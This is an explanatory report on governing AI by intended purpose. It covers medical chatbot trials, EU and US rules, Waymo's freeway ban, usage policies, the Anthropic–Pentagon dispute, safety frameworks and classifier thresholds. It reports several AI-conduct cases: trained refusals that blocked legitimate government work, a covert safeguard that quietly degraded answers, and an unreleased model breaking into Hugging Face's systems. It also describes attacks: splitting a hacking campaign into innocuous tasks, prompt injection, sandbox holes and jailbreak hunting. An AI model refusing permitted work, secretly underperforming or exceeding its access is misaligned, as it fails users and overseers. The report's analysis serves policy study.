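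Bean and colleagues also found that tests without human users would mostly have missed the problem. In several cases a model scored above 80% on exam questions about the relevant conditions while its users scored below 20%. When a second AI simulated the patient, it chose the right action 57.3% of the time, and its scores did not reliably predict how real people did. A company therefore needs to test its medical chatbot with members of the public to find out whether they can use it.

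Participants in the trial were paid £2.25 to imagine being ill, and real patients may try harder. The data come from August to October 2024, so the models are old, and OpenAI told KIOS that it has since corrected some of the problems. Nobody appears to have repeated the trial directly with current models. A Chinese trial, *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, enrolled 6,360 people to compare AI help with ordinary internet search and finished in July 2025, but its results do not seem to have been published.

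The closest later evidence is a Google study, *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), which randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit users to describe their symptoms to one of five versions of a chatbot built on Gemini 2.0 Flash. One version let the user lead the conversation. The other four drew out more information before giving a final list of possible diagnoses, and were about 28% more accurate on average. In 517 cases, the chatbot's five most likely diagnoses included the right one more often than lists from clinicians who had read the same conversations (odds ratio 2.56).

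That comparison is somewhat unfair to the clinicians, who could not ask their own questions, and the "right" diagnosis was whatever participants said a health professional had told them. The result still suggests that a product that interviews users can recover much of what they leave out. It does not show whether users then make better decisions, because Breda and colleagues measured the accuracy of the chatbot's list, not what people did with it, and had no group that went without AI.

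### How European law uses the supplier's purpose

Lawmakers can't run a trial for every use of every system, so they often sort systems by intended purpose. The EU's AI Act defines this as "the use for which that system is intended by the provider". The provider is the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. The law firm Freshfields explains that instructions, advertising, sales material and technical documents count as evidence of the intended purpose.

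A purpose can make a system "high-risk" in two ways. The Act has a list, known as Annex III, that covers uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and emergency triage, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. Alternatively, the AI may be part of a product that already needs an outside safety assessment under EU law, as many medical devices do. (The Act also bans a few purposes outright.)

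The provider of a high-risk system has to manage its risks, test its accuracy, document how it works and design it so that people can oversee it. The provider must also plan for reasonably foreseeable misuse, which is use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour. For example, a company might sell software that ranks job applicants so recruiters can decide whose CV to read first. The company should expect some recruiters to reject everyone below a certain rank without reading their CVs.

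Some systems on the list can be exempt from the high-risk label. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines* explains that exempt systems include those that only do a narrow procedural task or improve work that a person has already finished. A system that converts CVs to a common format might qualify, but one that profiles people never does. The European Commission's draft guidelines, published for consultation in May 2026, also say that human involvement does not by itself exempt a listed use from the high-risk category.

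A company that changes a system's purpose can take on the provider's duties. If a recruitment agency turns a general chatbot into a tool for scoring candidates, it becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even though it did not train the model. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* notes that the same applies to a company that puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies one. The original supplier must then give the new provider the information and technical access it needs, unless the supplier had clearly prohibited turning its system into a high-risk one.

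Most of this is not yet in force. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems on the list (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*) and on 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products (FPF, *EU AI Act Timeline*, 2026). The amendment also treats machinery separately, and the Commission must write equivalent AI requirements into the EU's machinery rules instead (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*).

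### When health software counts as a medical device

Under US law, the supplier's intent also matters, but who reads the output matters more. Software can be a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. In 2016 Congress exempted some software that supports clinical decisions. According to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), exempt software must meet four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or certain medical signals, it must work with medical information such as patient records or guidelines, it must advise a health professional, and that professional must be able to review the basis for the advice without relying mainly on the software.

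A tool that suggests possible diagnoses to a doctor and shows its reasoning may therefore not be regulated as a device. The same tool fails the third condition if it is offered to patients. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) confirms that the agency's existing device policies still cover software for patients and carers that meets the definition of a device.

The FDA revised its guidance on these conditions on 6 January 2026. It now intends not to enforce device rules on software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Two legal articles on JD Supra differ in how they describe another change. *"Deregulation" on the Menu* says the FDA removed automation bias (people's tendency to trust a machine too much) and time pressure from its discussion of one condition. *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* says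 software for time-critical decisions remains a device and the FDA still warns about automation bias. Both accounts can be right if the FDA now considers these factors under the requirement for independent review.

The US and the EU differ mainly in how much weight they give to human review. The US exempts the software partly because a professional can review its advice. The EU requires human oversight of high-risk systems but keeps the other duties in place. The finding that doctors wrongly rely on AI supports the European approach. But the same study found that AI made doctors more accurate, so rules that keep such tools out of clinics would also sacrifice some accuracy.

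### General-purpose models and the supply chain

All these rules work best when a product has a definite purpose, as a heart monitor does. ChatGPT might help with both a wedding speech and a question about chest pain. OpenAI told KIOS that more than 40 million people consult ChatGPT about health every day. Treating every general chatbot as a medical device would burden non-medical uses for no benefit, but relying on the supplier's general description would overlook the medical ones.

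Freshfields notes that under the Commission's draft guidelines, a supplier cannot avoid the high-risk label merely by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service. Secure Privacy says such a disclaimer fails if the marketing invites those uses. The FDA faces a similar problem with wellness products, which it regulates lightly. ArentFox Schiff's *FDA Issues Updated Guidance on Low-Risk General Wellness Devices* advises companies to avoid features that imply diagnosis. The maker of a step counter can follow that advice easily, but a general chatbot will discuss a diagnosis with anyone who asks unless its supplier prevents it.

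Defenders of purpose-based rules reply that the rules can assign duties at each step of the supply chain. The model's developer can test its general abilities and describe its limits. The company that builds a medical product on the model knows the product's purpose and can test it with patients, and the hospital knows its staff and can decide who must approve what. This is a good answer for products that businesses build, provided those businesses get the information they need. But a small software firm can't inspect how the model it rents was trained, and the supplier of a hosted model may update it after the firm has finished its tests.

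Duties along the supply chain do little to protect someone who types symptoms into a general chatbot at home. No business has changed the system's purpose, and the AI Act's duties for users do not cover personal use. The duty to plan for foreseeable misuse doesn't help either, because it applies only to systems that already count as high-risk. The person is left to rely on the supplier's own marketing and safeguards, and this is the situation in which Bean and colleagues found people struggling.

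### Where a driverless car may drive

Permission to use a driverless car can depend on the setting. Engineers use the term "operational design domain" for the conditions in which an automated vehicle is designed to run, which can include the type of road, the area, the speed, the weather and the time of day. A company might design a car for dry city streets but not for snow or mountain roads. The company defines the domain, but a regulator can allow the car in fewer conditions than the company wants.

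Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, drove on city streets for years before it began offering the public freeway rides in November 2025. In Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*, a Waymo engineering director explained that higher speeds make collisions more severe. Roadworks and police activity can also look different on a freeway.

Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) reports that seven Waymo cars drove between cones into closed freeway lanes on 18 May 2026. Waymo paused its freeway rides, recalled all 3,871 of its vehicles and returned to freeways in July with updated software. On 5 November, three cars entered a closed construction zone on Route 101, south of San Francisco. The next day, another car tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280.

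On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reported that the ban will stay until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problems. Waymo also stopped its freeway rides in other states, but *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reported that it was still testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. Waymo's service continued on city streets, at more than half a million trips a week. The DMV could act this narrowly partly because rules it had adopted in April let it restrict a fleet's operations without shutting the fleet down.

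Waymo has a strong safety record overall. The company reports 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human-driven cars and 95% fewer serious ones (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, 2026). The Los Angeles Times found in federal data that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling, although its accidents in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as it added cars (*California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*, 2026).

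The DMV's decision to stop freeway rides while leaving the city service alone seems reasonable. Waymo said the Route 101 incidents involved no injuries or collisions, but the failure had recurred after one attempt to fix it, in places where road crews work on foot. Riders who switch to human drivers may face a higher risk. However, the 82% figure doesn't establish this for freeways, because it covers all of Waymo's driverless miles and freeway rides were a recent addition.

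### From cars to AI agents

A similar approach could work for AI agents. A company might let an agent change code in a test environment but not on the servers its customers use, then widen the permission once it has evidence from the test environment. If the agent starts deleting files it shouldn't, the company can withdraw that one permission and leave the others in place. A good average record across all tasks would not be enough to restore the permission, just as good driving in the city doesn't show that a car can handle roadworks on a freeway.

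Agents are easier to confine than robotaxis in one respect. A car has to recognise a closed lane from cones and signs, and Waymo acknowledged in its recall notice that its software might fail to. An agent without a password for the payments system can't enter it merely by overlooking a boundary. But software boundaries can have holes, as Anthropic's tests in weakened sandboxes showed, and an agent with a web browser and an email account may have no clear boundary at all. Someone who wants an agent to misbehave can also hide instructions in a web page or message that it will read, whereas drivers rarely try to trick a robotaxi.

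Mistakes by agents are also harder for outsiders to see. Video of the Interstate 280 incident drew more than 3.3 million views, according to Freedom Bunker, but when an agent wrongly changes a company's records, perhaps only that company can find out. The safety of agents is also harder to measure. Waymo can compare its injuries per million miles with those of human drivers, but agents have no such common unit, since an hour spent sorting email carries very different risks from an hour spent moving money. To know whether an agent is safe enough for a job, a company therefore has to measure the agent's errors on that job, with the same permissions and human checks it will have in actual use.

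## Which purposes should an AI company refuse to serve?

A company can refuse to sell an agent for a job even after showing that it does the job well. The more reliably software picks faces out of a crowd, for example, the better it works for tracking dissidents. Companies refuse some uses because they object to them and others because they think the model isn't ready. The largest dispute of 2026, between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, involved both reasons.

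### From a written rule to a closed account

Suppliers put most of these limits in a usage policy, a public list of forbidden uses that customers accept as part of their contract. Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), a person accepts the terms by using ChatGPT. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* also applies to people who use other companies' products built on Claude, many of whom will never have read it. The current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*.

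Anthropic forbids some purposes and allows others with conditions. A clinic may use Claude to recommend a change in a patient's medication, but a qualified person must review the recommendation first, and the clinic must tell the patient that it used AI. If Claude controls a machine that could injure somebody, the limits on speed or force must come from the equipment or a separate controller, so that a bad output can't override them.

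Enforcement starts with the model's trained refusals and with classifiers, which misfire often enough that Anthropic tells users a block doesn't by itself mean they broke the rules. Staff can also review an account's history and, if they suspect a violation, warn the user or slow, limit, suspend or close the account. OpenAI's *Usage Policies* let users appeal. Anthropic forbids banned users from returning under another name, but it can enforce this only if it recognises them.

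Both companies make exceptions. Anthropic lets security and biology researchers apply for looser safeguards, and it can write separate terms for governments. An earlier version of its help page, *Exceptions to Our Usage Policy*, allowed selected agencies to analyse foreign intelligence but kept the bans on weapons design and domestic surveillance.

### Four sets of rules

The table compares those two policies with the December 2024 version of Google's Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy and with the licence for Llama 4, an open-weight model that Meta released in April 2025.

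| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Llama 4 licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | No design, production or testing, and no targeting software | No development, procurement or use | No separate rule, but a ban on helping with illegal goods and acts | No military use or weapons development |
| Surveillance | No tracking without consent, facial recognition or predictive policing | No face databases without consent, and no live biometric identification in public for police | No tracking or monitoring without consent | No use of sensitive personal data without a legal right to it |
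| Elections | No deception, impersonation or voter suppression | No campaigning at scale, lobbying or interference | No misleading claims about democratic processes | No separate rule, but a ban on disinformation |
| Sexual content | Nothing explicit | No sexual violence or non-consensual intimate content | No pornography, with exceptions for art and science | No sexual solicitation or exploitation of children |

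Many of the differences between companies' rules reflect what each company is willing to be associated with, and have little to do with how dangerous its model is. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* cover messages produced at scale for or against a candidate, so a campaign that asks for ten thousand honest leaflets breaks them. Anthropic's election rules mainly target deception. A novelist who uses the model to write a sexually explicit scene breaks Anthropic's rules, while OpenAI's list doesn't ban adult erotica as such.

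Companies' public rules also don't reliably show what governments may do. Meta's licence for Llama forbids military use, but in November 2024 Meta said that US defence agencies and their contractors could use the model. In February 2025, Google removed a promise not to build AI for weapons from its AI principles. Meta has the least power to enforce its rules, since it can do little more than sue someone who breaks the licence.

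### Why a purpose is harder to check than an identity

A customer's purpose is harder to check than their identity, which a supplier can check once against a document issued by someone else. No document certifies a purpose, and the customer can change their mind later. Whether a use is allowed may also depend on a fact outside the conversation. For example, Anthropic requires the owner's consent before anyone looks for flaws in a system.

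People can also split harmful work into harmless parts. Someone who wants to identify the organisers of a protest could ask a chatbot, on three separate days, to transcribe the names on some leaflets, match a list of names to a staff directory, and sort social media posts by time and place. Each request is ordinary office work, and only someone who sees all three can tell what they are for.

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it judged to be backed by the Chinese state had used its Claude coding agent to attack about thirty organisations. The hackers told the model that they worked for a security firm doing defensive tests, and they broke the attacks into small technical tasks. Anthropic noticed the pattern, closed the accounts and told the victims, but by then the group had broken into a few of the targets.

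A company can spot such patterns more easily by looking across many requests, as Anthropic does with the traffic it keeps. But a careful attacker can split the requests between companies, or run an open-weight model for the most suspicious part. Rules about purpose therefore do more to help a supplier cut off a customer it has caught than to prevent the first offence.

Anthropic knew the Pentagon was its customer but could not see what the Pentagon was doing with Claude. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in their dispute, found that the government's version of Claude scored prompts for risk but did not send the scores to Anthropic. The company couldn't read the prompts either, and its limits on military use existed only in a contract.

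### The two uses Anthropic refused

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's rules for the department were already much looser than its public policy. They allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without a human decision.

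That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions and kept those two. In January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term in every contract for AI services.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the refusal in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary handling the talks. He argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for weapons, where a mistake could be so grave. Anthropic also believed that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. Amodei offered to help the department move to another supplier.

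On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and called the concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise, the department would label it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to get Claude without the restrictions. That law lets the government compel companies to supply what national security requires.

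Anthropic refused. On the 27th President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology and gave departments such as Defense six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, then signed formal designations under two laws. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received one of the designations, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

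### What OpenAI agreed to

Within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced a deal to supply its models for the Pentagon's classified systems. According to OpenAI's public account, the contract allows all lawful purposes, the term Anthropic had rejected. But OpenAI said it still barred the use of its models for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons, and for high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores.

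The contract mostly defines these limits by reference to existing law. It bars the models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. This is narrower than a flat ban, because the department writes the policy. OpenAI said the contract refers to the laws and policies in force when the parties signed, so later changes would not loosen it. In March, after criticism, the two sides added a sentence under which the department would not intentionally use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans.

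OpenAI also relied on technical control. It said its models would run only in the cloud, with its own safeguards and with security-cleared OpenAI staff involved. Amodei, a competitor who had just lost the customer, called the safeguards "safety theater" in a leaked memo to employees. Outsiders can't check how they work on a classified network. As OpenAI described the arrangement, though, it kept more technical control than Anthropic had, since Anthropic could not alter or shut down a model after handing it over.

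### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts. The California case concerned a law that defines a supply chain risk as the danger that "an adversary may sabotage" a national security system or otherwise subvert it. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair process before doing so.

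Lin relied heavily on how the government had behaved. It had first warned that Anthropic might switch off or change Claude during an operation, but dropped that claim after learning that Anthropic had no such access. It then argued that Anthropic might tamper with a future version. Yet the department had kept negotiating with the company it considered a sabotage risk, and other agencies were discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos. Lin also said the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

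The second designation came under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The D.C. Circuit upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions". It held, however, that this law depends on what a supplier does, not why. It also said it had "no quarrel" with the California ruling.

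Its main reason was that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department could reasonably fear a defence system built on Claude might "fail to engage". The court pointed to government tasks that Claude had already refused. Lin's ruling also describes one such episode, in which the ordinary commercial model declined some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic then worked to fix the problem. The episode shows that trained restrictions can block legitimate government work, but it is weak evidence that Anthropic would secretly disable a weapon.

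Under the ruling, a customer can treat a limit trained into the model as a reason to call the supplier a security threat, but a limit that exists only in a contract is hard to enforce against a customer whose work is secret. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, thought Congress had meant the law for threats such as foreign sabotage, not for an American company that openly builds in safety restrictions.

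On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the panel had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that reaches every government contractor, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicts that the court will agree to the request because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small basis for a forecast.

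The Pentagon can currently keep Claude out of its systems, and its contractors can't use Claude in their work for it, but the rest of the government can use Claude. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warns that contractors relying on Claude face legal risk and disruption. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reported that Michael said on CNBC in November that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. Anthropic's public policy does forbid both, but the California record shows that Anthropic offered the department much looser terms.

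### Who should decide?

Anthropic's first argument for refusing some uses is that a company may decline to sell its product for them, and the buyer may go elsewhere. Its second is that it knows how its models fail. The second argument works much better for weapons than for surveillance, because tests can show whether Claude can tell a soldier from a farmer. But the Pentagon runs its own tests before it deploys a model, so it might reasonably reach a different answer, and a refusal based on reliability should end once the model is good enough.

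The surveillance objection is mostly about what the law ought to forbid. An AI company may notice early how easy it has become to combine millions of scattered records, but it has no special authority to decide whether the government may do so. The Pentagon's argument is stronger here, because voters can remove a president but not Amodei.

The government also has a practical complaint. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic had wanted the department to call it in real time for exceptions to its limits. A commander could not wait for a vendor to answer the phone during a missile attack. But the Northern District of California found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say over operations beyond its usage limits, and Amodei said publicly that military decisions belong to the government.

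The meaning of "lawful" is also less settled than it sounds. The department's own lawyers first decide what the law allows, and judges rarely review secret surveillance. An elected government includes the legislature, which could write rules for both uses. Until it does, a contract that permits all lawful uses lets the officials who want to use the model decide the hard cases.

The strength of these arguments depends on the number of suppliers. If dozens of companies sold comparable models, Anthropic's refusal would do little more than delay the Pentagon, which would have little reason to punish the company. Hegseth's remark about other vendors gives some support to this view. If only three companies had good enough models and all three refused, their executives would in effect be setting defence policy, and the case against a vendor's veto would be very strong.

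But when there are only a few suppliers, the government's power over them matters more too. Anthropic told the California court that the measures could cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. To avoid similar losses, the other companies might accept any term and keep quiet about what their models can't do. The government would then avoid refusals it dislikes but also lose technical warnings it needs. Having few suppliers is therefore a reason for the legislature to set the limits, since a law would bind every supplier and the department.

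### A purpose banned by law

An amendment to the European Union's AI Act bans "nudification" apps, which turn an ordinary photograph of someone into a fake nude. The European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (December 2026) that the ban took effect on 2 December. Pressure for it had grown in January, after people used Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, to make sexualised pictures of real women and children.

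The ban covers AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material, or intimate or sexually explicit images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's consent. A company may not offer a system in the EU for either purpose, or offer a more general system, such as an image generator, without reasonable measures to prevent such output. Businesses and other organisations may not use AI to make this material either. The rules also apply to foreign companies that sell in the EU. Breaking one of the Act's bans can bring a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

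The ban doesn't cover a teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate, because the Act's exemption for personal use applies here too. Criminal law has to deal with that case. Under a separate EU directive, member states have until June 2027 to make it a crime to share such images without consent.

Suppliers still can't tell from a photograph whether the person in it consented, so the law hasn't made this purpose any easier to verify. The cautious response is to block all sexual images of real people, including the few who consented, and society loses very little by doing so. Blocking everything that might help a weapons programme would also block a great deal of ordinary engineering, which is one reason a legal ban suits nudification better than most dual-use work. The AI Act would not have settled the Pentagon's dispute in any case, because it exempts systems used exclusively for military,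 defence or national security purposes.

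## When is a model safe enough to offer to everyone?

A developer can turn away a customer it distrusts, but when it offers a model to the public it has to assume that some users are criminals. The leading developers follow roughly the same steps in deciding whether to do so. They test the model for dangerous abilities and compare the results with capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which they have promised stronger protection. If the model crosses a threshold, they add safeguards and ask people to try to break them. Then they release the model to everyone, restrict it to users they have checked, or withhold it.

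OpenAI took GPT-6 Astra through these steps in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a "High" and a "Critical" threshold for each of three abilities: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI research that improves the AI itself. A model can reach the Critical threshold in cybersecurity by finding unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and building working attacks on them without human help. Astra scored 100% on the benchmark OpenAI first used, so that test could no longer measure the limits of its ability. OpenAI then built a new benchmark from 20 serious, recently disclosed browser flaws. Astra far outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol on it and also used two previously unreported flaws.

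OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced on 1 September that Astra was the first model to be rated Critical. In tests that tried to get round its cyber safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Classifiers and reviews of account activity are supposed to catch the rest. OpenAI judged this enough to release Astra to the public with the most advanced cyber work held back.

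The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified good enough safeguards. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after another unreleased model broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, and it held back its largest training run until 28 August. But it announced the Critical rating in the same post in which it judged the safeguards sufficient. A threshold like this delays a release only until the company itself decides that its safeguards are sufficient. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI is now rewriting the framework, most of which dates from 2023, because its models are reaching the levels the framework describes.

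### Three frameworks and the problem of careless rivals

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in 2023. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve developers that now have one. The table compares three of these frameworks, using the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, OpenAI's 2025 framework, and accounts of version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from April 2026.

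| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Two for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, one for automated research | High and Critical, for each of three abilities | Critical levels, with earlier "tracked" levels in some areas |
| Needed for a public release | A published risk analysis if the model is significantly more capable than earlier ones | Safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm | A written safety case |
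| Who approves | The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group | An internal governance body |
| If rivals are less careful | No promise to meet its industry-wide recommendations alone | May adjust its requirements, on conditions | Says its security measures work fully only if others adopt them |

Google DeepMind's new tracked levels trigger an assessment when a risk becomes significant but is not yet critical, according to frontierrisk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework* reports that some of the company's safety monitoring tools are still in development.

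Anthropic's policy has no threshold for hacking, although the company restricted Mythos because of the model's hacking ability. Anthropic rates cyber risk under a separate compliance framework. At all three companies, the people who approve a release work for the company that will profit from it.

The last row of the table has caused the most argument. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk had changed, and would have to announce the adjustment publicly. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to this provision when it appeared.

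Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. It had committed to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other companies did. It now separates the measures it will take regardless of other companies from those it thinks the whole industry should take, and says it can't commit to the industry-wide measures by itself. It argues that if one careful company paused while the others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the strongest models.

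That reasoning is sound but incomplete, and every company can apply it to every other. Anthropic tries to limit this problem with two promises about models that can automate or dramatically speed up AI research. If it has such a model and clearly leads its competitors, it will delay until it can make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe is contained. If all its competitors can make that case for their models, it will match them. Neither promise covers a close race in which some competitors are careless. Anthropic also concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. The board and the trust that oversees the company must approve any decision to go ahead that relies heavily on a comparison with rivals' models.

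The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group, concluded in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, replied in effect that people had made important decisions relying on the old promises. Both points can be true. The revised policy gives the public a more accurate account of what Anthropic will do, but it also shows how little anyone can rely on a voluntary promise that the company can rewrite.

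### How Anthropic released Fable 5

In April 2026 Anthropic had no safeguards it trusted enough to let the public use a model as capable as Mythos Preview. Less than three months later, it released a public version of its next model at that level, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*. The public version, Claude Fable 5, and the restricted version, Mythos 5, both launched on 9 June. They are the same model, but Fable 5 has stricter classifiers.

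When a classifier detected a request involving cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model through distillation, the system passed the request to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and told the user. Anthropic calls this a fallback, and found in early data that more than 95% of sessions had no fallbacks. A fallback inconveniences the user less than a refusal because Opus 4.8 can still answer most questions well, which made it easier for Anthropic to set the classifiers strictly.

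Before launching Fable 5, Anthropic paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, one that lets a user work with the model as if it had no safeguards. They found none in more than 1,000 hours. An outside partner sent the model single harmful requests about cyberattacks, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and it complied with none of the requests. However, the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a short first round of testing. Attackers can also spend far more than 1,000 hours once millions of people have access. Anthropic thinks nobody can make a model impossible to jailbreak, so it aims to make jailbreaks slow and expensive enough that it can spot an attacker before they do much with one.

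Fable 5 also launched with a safeguard that users couldn't see. It made the model less effective when someone asked for help building advanced AI, including work on the systems used to train large models. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic (quoted in Willison, 2026). *Behold Mythos!*, in the newsletter The Batch, reported that the policy analyst Dean Ball called it "shockingly hostile" to do this without telling the user. Anthropic soon switched to visible fallbacks or refusals for these requests too. Users who don't know about a safeguard may trust a bad answer. They also won't know to take the work elsewhere or complain about a mistake, so Anthropic will never hear that its classifier was wrong.

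### The safety margin

A classifier can mistakenly let a harmful request through (a false negative) or block a harmless one (a false positive). Anthropic accepts more false positives to reduce false negatives. It deliberately blocks some requests that it believes are probably harmless, and allows only those that look very clearly safe. It calls the blocked but probably harmless requests the safety margin.

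For cybersecurity, Anthropic sorts requests into four groups:

- Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware or sabotaging a power station. The classifiers should block all of these.
- High-risk dual use, such as building exploits or testing a network by breaking into it. Security professionals do this every day, but Fable 5 blocks it because it can't tell who has permission.
- Low-risk dual use, such as finding flaws that other available models could also find. Anthropic considers this mostly defensive, yet it blocks a large share of it as part of the margin.
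- Benign uses, such as debugging or installing security updates. Any block here is probably a false positive.

The boundary between the middle two groups depends on what other companies' models can do. If only Fable 5 could find a certain kind of flaw, Anthropic would want to block it from doing so. Once many models can find that kind of flaw, blocking mainly stops defenders from fixing it. A safeguard that makes sense now may therefore be pointless in six months, even if the model hasn't changed.

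Anthropic gave Fable 5 a much larger safety margin than any earlier model and has adjusted it several times since. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic added a stricter classifier when the model returned after its suspension in June. In over 99% of cases, the classifier blocked the technique that had caused the trouble, but it also flagged ordinary coding and debugging more often. Anthropic then loosened the restrictions for the next version, Fable 5.1, which may look for software flaws but not build exploits for them. In *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic predicts about 60% fewer cyber interventions per session in its coding tool.

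### Why nearly every flag is false

Outsiders don't know how many Fable 5 sessions are malicious, so the figures in this example are invented, except for the 5%, which is Anthropic's upper bound for sessions with a fallback. Suppose that 10 sessions in 1,000,000 are malicious, and that the classifiers flag 5% of all sessions (50,000) and catch 9 of the 10. Only 9 of the 50,000 flags are then correct, or about one in 5,600.

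The classifiers in this example are quite good. They flag 90% of malicious sessions and only 5% of sessions overall, so a flagged session is 18 times more likely to be malicious than the average session. But only one in 100,000 sessions is malicious, so if Anthropic closed every flagged account, it would punish thousands of innocent people for each attacker it caught. Passing the request to a weaker model is a much more proportionate response to such weak evidence.

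Moving the threshold affects some users far more than others. Suppose 40,000 of the million sessions belong to security professionals and biologists, whose legitimate work resembles misuse, and nearly all the rest belong to people doing unrelated things. The figures below are also invented, and the flagged session counts are rounded.

| Threshold | Malicious sessions caught, of 10 | Specialists' sessions flagged, of 40,000 | Other harmless sessions flagged, of 960,000 |
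|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 6 | 8,000 (20%) | 2,000 (0.2%) |
| Middle | 9 | 30,000 (75%) | 20,000 (2%) |
| Strict | 10 | 38,000 (95%) | 112,000 (12%) |

Going from loose to middle catches three more malicious sessions and flags 40,000 more harmless ones. Going from middle to strict catches one more and flags another 100,000. Whether a stricter setting is worth it depends on the harm $h$ that an average missed session would do and the cost $k$ of a false flag. If the change adds $\Delta F$ false flags and catches $\Delta M$ more malicious sessions, it pays when

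$$h > k\,\frac{\Delta F}{\Delta M}$$

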